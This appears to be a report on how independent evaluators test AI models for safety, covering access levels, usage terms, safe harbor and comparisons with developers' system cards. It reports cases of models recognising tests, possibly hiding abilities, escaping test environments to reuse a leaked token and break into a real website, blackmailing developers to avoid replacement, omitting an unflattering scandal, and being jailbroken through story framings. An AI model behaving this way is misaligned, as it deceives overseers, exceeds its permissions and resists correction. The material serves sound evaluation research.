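A failure is also easier to check than a clean result. Readers can look at the transcript, decide for themselves whether the reply is harmful, and send the same prompt to the model. Their main worries are that the author invented the transcript or led the model into the harmful reply. Believing a clean result takes much more trust in a stranger working alone, because readers have to accept that the prompts were hard enough, the elicitation was adequate, the judge missed nothing important, and the author didn't leave out any failures.

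A single failure can lose its advantage as evidence over a run with no failures when the question is how *often* the model fails. Kaur compares a model that fails on 1% of prompts with one that fails half as often. After 520 prompts, no failures is 1.4 times stronger as evidence than a single failure. Both results favour the safer model, because the worse one would be expected to fail about five times. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure points to the worse model and is 1.7 times stronger as evidence than no failures.

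A solo evaluator with a few hundred varied prompts can support the claim that a certain failure isn't common, but can't show that a rare and catastrophic one is absent. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests would take 300,000 trials without a failure. A documented failure also doesn't show how frequent the behaviour is, so an author who tried 10,000 prompts to find one should report that number.

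Clean results are weaker evidence still when models can recognise tests. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that three Claude models never sabotaged safety research in simulated work at an AI company. The simulation was realistic enough that the models couldn't reliably distinguish real tasks run inside it from actual use. When asked, however, they could still tell the alignment tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves revealed that they were tests. The institute also warns that its tests might miss a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

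OpenAI reports in its playbook that Apollo Research found something similar in GPT-5.5. The model answered correctly even when it had reason to think that a high score might block its release. But in 52% of those cases, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. Apollo Research could see this because OpenAI gave it the model's reasoning records, which people working alone rarely get.

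A solo evaluator can search the visible replies for remarks about being tested, but a model may notice the test without saying so. A better check is to mix test transcripts with real conversations and ask the model which are which. The evaluator can also make the scenario more realistic and see whether the failure rate changes. This helps check failures too, since a model that takes a scenario for a game may do things it wouldn't do to a real person.

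### What the guidance asks for, and what one person can manage

PREP-Eval, the network's guidance and OpenAI's playbook agree on most points but have different priorities. In PREP-Eval, Carro and colleagues care most about the order of events. Their "desirable minimum" is a time-stamped plan before the study and a final report that explains every departure from it. The network focuses on running the test properly, while OpenAI focuses on what the result can support and what might have distorted it.

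| Task | PREP-Eval | International network | OpenAI | Can one person do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Time-stamped plan | Precise definition of what the test measures | Type of claim, named in the report | Yes |
| Describe the set-up | Records of each phase | Model version, provider, code version, settings | Model, harness, tools, safeguards, budget | Yes |
| Report changes | Departures from the plan, with reasons | Every setting tried, with reasons | Changes of harness between evaluations | Yes |
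| Bring out the model's best | Justified choice of method | Tuning on separate items | Strongest credible harness and budget | Only for cheap tasks |
| Check the scores | Tests of assumptions and unusual results | Judge compared with people on a sample | Review for shortcuts, refusals and faulty tasks | Yes, for small studies |
| Look for test recognition | No separate task | Report of any visible signs | Reasoning records where needed | Partly |

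Most of these tasks require time rather than money. PREP-Eval is meant particularly for small and medium-sized teams, and its plan can be a short document. OpenAI's demands are the hardest to meet in full, because doing so takes a large budget and sometimes access that only the developer can grant. OpenAI also asks people who test its models' capabilities to include at least one run through Codex, its coding tool. That is reasonable, because many users will use the models through Codex, but an outside evaluator may want to compare it with a harness that OpenAI didn't build.

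The larger problem is that two of the three documents leave out the kind of study that solo evaluators most often publish. The network excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, attacks on safeguards, and tests that evaluators build themselves. OpenAI covers safeguards but excludes misalignment and behavioural tendencies, saying that the field needs more work on how the harness affects them. Spiral-Bench and SnitchBench are both home-made tests of behavioural tendencies, so neither document covers them. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, doesn't fill this gap either. PREP-Eval does cover such studies, and one of its worked examples is an attempt to find prompts that make GPT-3 say false things.

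The network's guidance also doesn't specify which tasks evaluators should do first when they can't do them all. In advice that the AISI summarises, France's evaluation institute suggests starting from the decision the work will inform and running a light test first to see whether there is anything to pursue. A solo evaluator might run 30 varied prompts once each and read every reply themselves. If they found a failure, they would run a control next, and only then a larger preregistered test with new prompts.

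## What an outsider can test, and on what terms

An evaluator needs a working account with the developer for a light test of 30 prompts, for a control and for a larger run. The account determines how much of the model she can see, and the developer's terms restrict what she may send to it. Both limit what she can claim from a solo study, however well she designs it.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send text and read the model's replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word, or lets the evaluator train the model further on her own data. White-box access adds all of the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes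 while producing an answer, and its gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would change that answer.

Invited testers with black-box access may still get much more than the public. Some use a "helpful-only" version, which the developer hasn't trained to refuse harmful requests. Others can switch off the safety filters or read the model's raw reasoning. A solo evaluator usually gets only the released product. The table runs from what anyone can use to what developers keep inside the company.

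| Access | Who has it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Anyone | How the product answered a particular user on a particular day | Whether the model, its instructions or a filter caused the answer |
| Public API | Anyone with an account | How often the released model does something under stated settings | How the app behaves, or what the model could do without its safeguards |
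| Reduced safeguards | Invited testers | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | How the product treats ordinary users |
| Raw reasoning | Invited testers | Whether the model couldn't do a task or chose not to | That it had no other reasons, since it may not write them all down |
| Word probabilities, further training | A few invited testers | More precise rates from fewer runs, and a firmer upper limit on ability | Everything that full access to the internals might uncover |
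| Weights and full internals | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Abilities and hidden behaviours that prompts don't bring out | What safeguards surround the model in a product |
| Internal records | The developer and people it admits | Whether the company's claims match its own tests | How the released model behaves today |

Word probabilities spare evaluators from asking a model the same question many times. If a model answers "yes" to a question 3% of the time, an evaluator who sees only its answers needs hundreds of calls to estimate that rate, but one call is enough if the evaluator can see the probabilities. Developers have a reason to withhold them, though, because outsiders can use them to work out a model's size and structure.

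One kind of access rarely makes up for the lack of another. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger. A backdoor is very hard to find with only black-box access, even for an evaluator who has all the training data.

A solo evaluator's main limitation is that she can't establish the most a model can do. When a model fails to help with a cyberattack through the public API, it may lack the skill, its training may have taught it to refuse, or a filter may have blocked the answer. The evaluator can report that the product didn't help her, but not that the model couldn't have. A harmful answer is easier to interpret. Because it got past the safeguards that API customers face, it is better evidence of danger to the public than the same answer from a helpful-only version.

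### Apps that differ and models that change

In a consumer app, the developer supplies a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see), tools, filters and sometimes a memory of earlier conversations. An evaluator who uses the API chooses many of these herself. This is a likely reason why Kirgis and colleagues found ChatGPT-4o so much worse through the API than in the chat window. Charnock and colleagues include the system prompt and the model's tools in the minimum information that outside evaluators need, but a solo evaluator often has to work without these details. She can still repeat a small part of her study in the app by pasting in the messages by hand, as Kirgis and colleagues did.

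Models also change after release, sometimes without notice. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) worry that a developer could deliberately submit a cautious model for testing and then sell a more permissive one. They suggest giving every version an identifier that reveals nothing else about it, so that evaluators and users can confirm they have the same model.

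Someone who tests the released model avoids that trick, but her study may be harder to replicate. If another researcher gets a different result two months later, readers can't tell whether the first study was wrong or the model has changed. To help with this, she can run a short, fixed set of prompts at the start and end of the study and publish the answers. Anyone repeating the work can run the same set first to see whether the model still behaves as it did. Anthropic also gives some users access to certain retired models on request, at the normal price.

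Open-weight models remove much of this difficulty. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download them and keep an unchanging copy. DeepSeek-R1, which did so badly on Spiral-Bench, is one such model. The evaluator can examine its activations, and no company can close her account halfway through. White-box methods have proved most useful on open models, according to Charnock and colleagues, who knew of no outside evaluator that had tried them on a closed one by January 2026. (That was before OpenAI admitted Goodfire.)

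Large open models need expensive hardware, so a solo evaluator may have to rent it or settle for a smaller model. Results from open models also don't carry over to Claude or GPT. Because users can retrain an open model, testing the released version shows little about what a determined person could turn it into. Tests of retrained versions matter more for open models than for models that stay on the developer's servers.

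### What the terms of service forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as weapons development. Neither ban appears among the November revisions in the change log, so both are probably older. The policies don't define unsolicited safety testing. They allow "model evaluation and benchmarking", provided nobody uses the results to train a competing model or tries to extract a model's protected reasoning.

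Read literally, the ban covers almost every solo safety evaluation of an OpenAI model, but OpenAI doesn't seem to read it that way. In 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators who independently test a released model may publish without its approval, and its playbook advises outsiders on how to test well. Still, a solo evaluator has to rely on the company's tolerance, because the written terms give her little protection.

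Anthropic's *Usage Policy* doesn't ban safety testing in general, but it forbids users to bypass the company's guardrails without prior authorisation, including by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs". ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such policies, dates the current version to 12 November. A test like Spiral-Bench, in which a simulated user only talks about his delusions, appears to be allowed. The invented study in which an evaluator sends 300 requests for help with a scam probably isn't. The same policy applies to Claude bought through a cloud provider.

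Both companies watch for violations. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), and users can appeal its decisions. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access, suspend them or close their accounts, but it says that running into a block isn't in itself evidence of a violation.

Anthropic's staff act when the share of an account's prompts that break the rules reaches a threshold. This could catch an evaluator sooner than a scammer, because nearly every prompt in a test of harmful requests looks like a violation, while a scammer may also use the account for a lot of ordinary work. Anthropic also forbids anyone it has banned from using another account, so an evaluator could lose access to Claude for her other research.

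Fear of suspension can also bias a study in a way that readers can't see from the results. If an evaluator leaves out her harshest prompts, she will find fewer failures, and readers will think the model is safer than it is. She should report which tests she avoided because of the terms.

Free credits don't solve this. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), the programme covers only standard models and doesn't exempt its members from the usage policy. Anthropic reviews applications once a month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't explain rejections. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can get an exemption through that employee, who can ask for it internally. The surest way to test Claude aggressively without risking an account is therefore to work closely with someone at Anthropic, which independent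 evaluators are supposed to avoid.

Specialists have other routes. Anthropic's verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences let approved users work with adjusted safeguards. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, which pays people who report ways of misusing its products. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reported that the problem needn't be a conventional security flaw but must have the potential to cause material harm. A finding that a chatbot is slightly too flattering would therefore be hard to submit.

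### Safe harbor since 2024

A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its models in good faith and within stated rules. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking AI companies to offer one. The organisers explained the proposal on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University.

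Researchers have asked AI companies for two promises. Under a legal safe harbor, a company wouldn't sue good-faith researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, or under the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. Under a technical safe harbor, it wouldn't suspend their accounts or otherwise obstruct their tests. In return, researchers would follow the company's disclosure policy when reporting flaws, protect people's privacy, and avoid harming users or disrupting the service.

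The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher and an attacker may send identical prompts. The organisers acknowledged this and suggested that independent third parties help review applications or disputed suspensions. They also pointed out that strict terms mainly deter honest people from investigating weaknesses that malicious users can still exploit.

OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", wording that may not cover a person without an academic post. Overall, progress was slow. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven large developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. The report shares authors with the original proposal, so it judged companies against its authors' own standard, though the restrictive terms it described were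 public.

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes for other firms, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, standard wording that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it grants researchers limited exemptions from its terms and promises not to take legal action against them. If someone else sues, the company will make known that the research was in good faith. The statement covers only research on the company's own systems that is reported to the company. It doesn't expressly require the company to keep researchers' accounts open, though an exemption from the terms would remove the usual reason for closing one.

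Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbor, whereas its older safe harbor, for conventional security research, is on by default in new programmes. Anthropic runs its jailbreak bounty through HackerOne, but the bounty's published rules don't mention the AI safe harbor. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control over outside testing. Neither company answered CyberScoop's request for comment.

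The EU's AI Code of Practice, by contrast, normally requires signatories to bring in evaluators, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they have made reasonable efforts and found nobody suitable. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the evaluators should get adequate access, information, time and resources. The access could include activations and model versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the evaluators' test data without permission.

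Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring at least 20 business days for most evaluations, and as giving outside evaluators access to lightly safeguarded versions of released models, including the models' reasoning, so they can monitor them. Solo evaluators already monitor released models, so this access could help them more than any right to test before release. But the Code requires developers to involve qualified evaluators, not to give access to everyone who asks.

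### What invited testers deal with

In July 2026, several invited testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*) that developers were giving them far less time to test models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Invited testers also often share a single API connection with other teams and soon reach its usage limit. An individual testing a released model faces usage limits too, but has no launch date to meet.

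Costs are rising too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and his company would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Individual researchers are unlikely to fund that work from their own savings.

Models then acted outside their test environments, and OpenAI (2026) described two of these incidents in a post of 4 August. The AISI had deliberately given agents internet access and switched off OpenAI's cybersecurity filters, but hadn't told the agents exactly how they could use the internet. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions the AISI documented, and in one of them it reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public.

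The other incident was at Irregular, a private testing company, which had meant to keep its exercise offline. A configuration mistake left the model connected to the internet, and it broke into a real website that happened to have the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky tests and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, passwords, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and incident reporting. These checks are sensible, but they will probably favour large organisations. The AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after its evaluation began, and staff contained the problem within about an hour. A researcher running agents at home has no such team, so she would do better to keep them offline and to confirm that they are offline before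 she starts.

### Deeper access and the freedom to publish

Evaluators often have to accept limits on what they can publish in return for deeper access. Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, for example, requires participants to sign a broad non-disclosure agreement. Individuals can apply, and those accepted get free use of a special version of the latest model and can earn up to $35,000 for a new technique that defeats its biological safeguards across many questions.

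Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) allows participants to say that the programme exists and that they took part. They need permission to publish the techniques they find, even after Anthropic has fixed the weakness, or to reveal anything about the models they tested. OpenAI's biological bug bounty also requires a non-disclosure agreement.

There is a good case for secrecy when the finding would help someone make a weapon. The case is much weaker for a statement such as "I found two techniques, and Anthropic fixed one of them", which would help readers judge the safeguards without helping an attacker. If a participant isn't allowed to say this, her work can't make anything she publishes more credible, even if it was excellent.

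Established evaluators face similar limits before a model's release. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said that evaluators need its approval to publish about pre-release tests. According to Anthropic's entry, evaluators may publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts their work. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said its evaluators could publish after release without approval. So developers can give early access without requiring approval to publish, though these are the companies' own descriptions of their practices.

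Evaluators can depend on a company's goodwill even when their contract guarantees the right to publish. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on companies' "good side" because access is voluntary.

Several proposals would let developers grant more access without losing control of their secrets. An evaluator could run grey-box or white-box tests through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on the company's premises. Critics worried that OpenAI might train on FrontierMath's problems, and Bucknall and colleagues also want to protect evaluators from that kind of misuse. They explore using cryptography and secure hardware to protect each side's secrets during a test. Charnock and colleagues note that some of these tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and that one existing method requires everyone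 involved to be online at once.

Even if such tools worked perfectly, the developer would still decide who could use them. The 2024 proposal for independent review of access applications does more to solve that problem, because a company couldn't quietly turn down its critics. It would especially help solo evaluators, who have no institution to argue for them. But someone would have to pay the reviewers, and developers would have to accept their decisions.

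Until such a system exists, a solo evaluator can preserve some of her freedom by first testing the released model through the public API and publishing what she finds. If a question remains that she can answer only with deeper access, such as whether the model or a filter refused her requests, she can then apply for that access and tell readers which later work falls under an agreement. Signing an agreement first is riskier, because it may be hard to prove that a later finding doesn't rely on what she saw in confidence.

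## How a solo study compares with a developer's system card

By the time a solo evaluator tests a released model, the developer has usually published a system card about it. When the solo study and the system card disagree, which to believe depends on the claim, because the evaluator and the developer have different kinds of evidence.

### What a system card contains

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, is 213 pages, and OpenAI's for GPT-5.2 is 27. Both companies mainly report tests that their own staff designed and ran.

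OpenAI built a test set for its GPT-5.5 Instant card from conversations that represent hard cases in real use. It chose cases its existing models weren't yet handling well, because models had started to score near the top on its earlier tests. The company warns that the resulting error rates don't describe average traffic. In its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI adds that scores from older cards generally aren't comparable with the new ones, since its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. Each card includes scores for a few earlier models, but readers can't follow a longer trend by comparing old cards. A solo evaluator can show a longer trend by giving every new model the same prompts and using the same grader.

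Companies publish some unflattering results. Prompt injection attacks hide instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Anthropic reported that these attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when Opus 4.6 reasoned first and 14.8% when it didn't, although reasoning had made earlier models safer.

Developers can also test versions that the public never gets, and can let outside specialists test them. SecureBio tested a pre-release checkpoint, a saved version of an unfinished model, on four sets of biology questions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the checkpoint scored higher than every other model SecureBio had tested. Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused to answer 35–90% of the questions in two of the other sets. After SecureBio corrected for those refusals, they were the only models that scored higher than the checkpoint on those sets. A solo evaluator with an ordinary account would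 face the same refusals and might get too few answers to make that correction.

The version testers see may differ from the one customers get. OpenAI tested a near-final version of its o1 model and said in its system card that the finished product might perform differently. Anthropic ran its last rounds of tests on the same version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it released, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

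A solo evaluator has no substitute for evidence from inside a closed model. In one test, Opus 4.6 gave detailed guidance on making fentanyl, even though its private reasoning showed that it had recognised the drug. In another test, Opus 4.5 came across an invented scandal about Anthropic in its search results and wrote a positive summary that left it out. Anthropic's researchers looked at the model's internal activity and found a pattern that they associate with holding back one's true thoughts. They also reported that a pattern linked to refusing harmful instructions had weakened during training. An outsider could have noticed that the summary was misleading but couldn't have gathered this evidence about why the model wrote it.

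Many system cards include results from outside testers. The card for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a section on tests by the AISI. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, the AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as earlier models to compromise safety research. Simula's summary gives the ratio without the underlying rates, so Mythos 5's rate may still be small.

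OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside work: organisations run their own tests, panels of experts try the model on tasks from their own fields, and reviewers assess OpenAI's methods. Reviewers did this when OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. It offers to pay all of its outside testers, whatever they find, but its contracts treat everything an unreleased model produces as confidential, including the tester's own work with it. The outside section of a system card therefore gives readers a second assessment of the model, but they may see only what the company has cleared.

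The company also has to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) compares how OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reach that judgement in eight release documents. Samadi prefers documents that let readers trace the reasoning from a measured ability, through a danger threshold and the safeguards, to the remaining risk. Anthropic and Meta each gave enough of their reasoning for readers to disagree with the decision. In its card for Claude 4, Anthropic said it hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, but couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with the stricter protections. Meta said that its Muse Spark model had probably reached a high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and that the safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable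 level.

### Point by point

| | System card | Solo study |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Unreleased versions, private reasoning, internals, training records | The released model, through an app or API |
| Resources | Teams of staff and a large computing budget | One person's time and a few hundred or thousand dollars |
| Stake in the result | The company wants to sell the model, and to keep its customers' trust | Usually no contract, but perhaps credits, a hoped-for job or an audience |
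| Choice of tests | Largely set by the company's own safety framework | Whatever the author finds important, usually one or two behaviours |
| Reproducibility | Often poor, because the tests and harness are private | Good if the author publishes everything, until the model changes |
| Timing | At release, often after a rushed test period | After release, with no deadline |
| Correction | The company can issue updates, but outsiders can rarely find errors in private tests | Readers can find errors in open data, but nobody can make the author fix them |
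| Accountability | Regulators, customers and the press can hold the company to its claims | The author's reputation, if the author has one |

A developer clearly has more access and resources than a solo evaluator, but it has to work faster. *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out that developers write their reports on tight commercial schedules, and that their in-house teams and outside testers work under intense time pressure. A solo evaluator has no such deadline, but her findings may come too late to affect the decision to release the model.

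The difference in choice of tests is important because a company's framework focuses on a few catastrophic risks and can leave gaps even there. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave priority to biological risks and didn't cover chemical ones. A solo evaluator can't safely test for chemical risks at home, but she can study ordinary harms that no framework mentions. SnitchBench and Spiral-Bench both began as solo tests for such harms.

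### How well the cards support their conclusions

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, June 2025) examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic used their test results to argue that their models weren't too dangerous. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion. The models seemed to score high on many tests of dangerous abilities, particularly in biological weapons and hacking, which on its face suggests that they could be dangerous.

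Suppose a company reports that its model answers virology questions better than most specialists, then concludes that the model gives terrorists little help. That may be true, since building a weapon takes more than answering questions. But unless the company says which result would have worried it, and why this one didn't, it's hard to see how any score could have led to a different conclusion.

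Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies did too little to bring out their models' full abilities, and that they published too little for outsiders to judge how much this mattered. He was already a public critic of the companies on a site called AI Lab Watch, but this matters less than it would for a test result, because anyone can read the published documents he assessed and disagree. Similarly, one commenter on his post had expected a thorough account of how Claude, in a test, blackmailed the developers who tried to replace it, but found only several lines about it in the Claude 4 card.

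While his criticism concerned what models can do, a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a similar case about how they tend to behave. The author argues that current alignment tests are less reliable than developers claim in their system cards and risk reports. Models probably know when someone is testing them, and they could plausibly hide abilities on purpose. The author also criticises METR for relying on such tests, but credits it with being less certain about them than the developers are. Outside testers who use similar methods can therefore miss the same problems as a developer.

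*STREAM (ChemBio)* turns some of these complaints into a checklist for tests of chemical and biological ability. Its first author, Tegan McCaslin, is an independent researcher, and her co-authors come from METR, SecureBio, the research centre GovAI and Stanford. They consulted 23 experts, including some at AI companies. The checklist asks developers to say, among other things:

- which results would show that the model has a dangerous ability, and which would rule it out;
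- which safeguards were on during the test;
- how an automatic grader compares with human graders or with other automatic ones;
- what evidence would prove the overall conclusion wrong;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

The paper uses OpenAI's system card for o3 to show why such details matter. The card reported results on ProtocolQA, a published test of laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI had changed the multiple-choice questions to open-ended ones. OpenAI disclosed the change, which made the test harder and more realistic, but readers couldn't compare o3's score with older ones or, without a full description, recreate the new version. If publishing a detail would help someone make a weapon, the paper suggests that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government safety institute, and include that body's statement in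 the card.

The checklist covers only how well a company reports its tests. A card could satisfy every item and describe a useless test.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed and colleagues (2025) applied the checklist to the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, but still recommended more openness where reporting was limited. Reed had helped to write the standard, so the paper was partly a demonstration that the standard works.

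*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. Of these results, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Both the developer and an outsider had published results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and developers reported none.

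That zero may exaggerate the difference. Much of the collection comes from leaderboards and from testing software that can record settings automatically, so a developer that describes its settings in the text of a long report may get no credit for doing so. The outsiders also aren't typical solo evaluators, since the results came from 30 organisations. Still, 16.6% is low, and one person can easily beat it by publishing a settings file.

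The paper also found that only one organisation had reported results for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so readers can seldom compare scores from different sources. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had published the same measure for the same model, their scores differed by more than 5%. Chance variation, which the paper didn't allow for, would account for some of these differences. When a solo study and a card report different scores, the most likely explanation is therefore a difference in set-up or chance, and it would be rash to accuse either side of dishonesty.

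On public benchmarks, safety results come mostly from outsiders. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of the pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with about 15% on benchmarks where models carry out tasks with tools. But many of the tests that developers rely on in their system cards are private, so nobody else could report on them.

Simula compared Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its analysis shows that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal harnesses, private methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public API doesn't offer. For a while, outsiders couldn't test the models at all, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order. Simula wrote its summary during the shutdown, when the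 card was the main evidence available.

Simula's sharpest criticism is about emphasis. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 compromised safety research more often than earlier models, was easier to attack through prompt injection, and handled self-harm less well, but it gave these findings little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Simula calls this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows. Someone who read only the summary would be misled, though the full card contains most of the facts.

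Simula also praised Anthropic for telling readers more than OpenAI or Google did about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. However, Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that it used to give. OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 showed similar declines in safety, so Simula treats the problem as industry-wide. Michael Riegler, who led the analysis, also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards*, so the two works aren't entirely independent.

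Anthropic added a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. This is a particular concern for solo evaluators, who might test those tasks through the API and report that the model was mediocre when the safeguard had lowered its performance. Reading the system card before designing a study is the best protection against this sort of mistake.

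### A study that checked its findings against the cards

In 2026 a fellow on the MATS research programme tested how well Claude models follow Anthropic's constitution, a document of about 30,000 words on the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The fellow then compared the findings with five system cards. The fellow seems to have done most of the work, but had two supervisors and spent about $9,000, so it wasn't quite a solo study.

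With help from Claude, the fellow split the constitution into 205 testable statements, such as that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The fellow then used Petri, a free auditing tool from Anthropic, to test each statement with an AI auditor. The auditor invented a scenario and put pressure on the model for up to 30 turns, with simulated tools where needed. A judge model scored each conversation on 38 scales and flagged the suspicious ones. Other AI agents read the flagged conversations to decide which contained real violations, and the fellow checked a sample by hand.

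The fellow published two sets of counts:

| Model | Violation rate in the main results | Violation rate from the appendix's counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% (4 of 205) | 1.0% (2 of 205) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% (7 of 238) | 2.5% (6 of 241) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% (9 of 204) | 3.4% (7 of 204) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% (15 of 205) | 3.9% (8 of 205) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% (33 of 267) | 10.1% (27 of 267) |
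| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.0% (30 of 200) | 13.5% (27 of 200) |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% (31 of 207) | 10.6% (22 of 207) |

The columns should match but don't. The appendix also has far fewer flagged conversations, so the rule for flagging them probably changed. A colleague or an editor might have caught this. It doesn't undermine the main finding that newer Claude models break the constitution much less often than Sonnet 4 did. Allowing for chance, Sonnet 4's rate in the main results is between 11% and 21%, and Sonnet 4.6's is between 1% and 5%. These results can't show that Sonnet 4.6 is better than Opus 4.6. The individual rates are also rough, because the fellow ran most scenarios only once.

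The judging is a bigger weakness. The checking process confirmed only 129 of the 310 conversations flagged in the main results, so the final numbers depend heavily on the checkers. Claude models served as the auditor, the judge and the checkers. One reader objected that Claude might not have a neutral understanding of its own constitution, and that other models might disagree with it. The objection is fair, and having a GPT or Gemini model check the same 310 conversations would have largely answered it.

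The study had ties to both Google and Anthropic, whose models it tested. Both supervisors, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, work at Google DeepMind. If that had biased the study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro would probably have done well, but it did far worse than the newer Claude models. The results favored Anthropic, which supplied the tool and the judges but apparently no money. The choice of tool and judges is therefore a more plausible source of bias than the supervisors' employer.

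The standard also favoured Claude, because GPT-5.2 wasn't designed to follow Anthropic's constitution. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke OpenAI's own published rules 3.6% of the time, compared with 15% for Anthropic's. Sonnet 4.6 broke OpenAI's rules 5.6% of the time, in eleven cases. The fellow judged that in three of these it had followed a different philosophy, for instance when it told a user about confidential instructions that OpenAI would have wanted kept secret. The 15% figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves seven times as badly as Sonnet 4.6.

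The comparison with the cards produced three kinds of result. In some cases, the first kind, the study found failures that the company's tests had missed. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one of its tests, but Petri got the same model to write about 600 lines of code for attacking industrial control systems by presenting the job as training for security staff. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a score of 0.975 on a test made up of known jailbreaks, but the chat version dropped its safeguards when its instructions said that it was in a safety evaluation. Both companies' tests used fixed requests, while the auditor could build up a story. The study shows that the companies' figures, even if accurate, don't measure how the models respond to a determined user.

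In other cases, the system cards reported worse behavior than the study did. Tests with Petri found no violations of the constitution's absolute prohibitions by Opus 4.6, but Anthropic had caught the same model giving guidance on fentanyl. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 4.6 completed criminal tasks in spreadsheets when it worked through a graphical interface, though it refused them in text. The study couldn't detect this because its conversations took place in text. It also didn't measure how well models sabotage work in secret.

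Anthropic reported in a system card that Opus 4.6 could tell real use from a simulation 80% of the time, up from 72% for Opus 4.5. All of Petri's scenarios were simulations, so part of newer models' improvement over older ones could come from noticing the test and behaving better. The study can't separate this effect from a real improvement, and readers who skipped the card might not have considered it.

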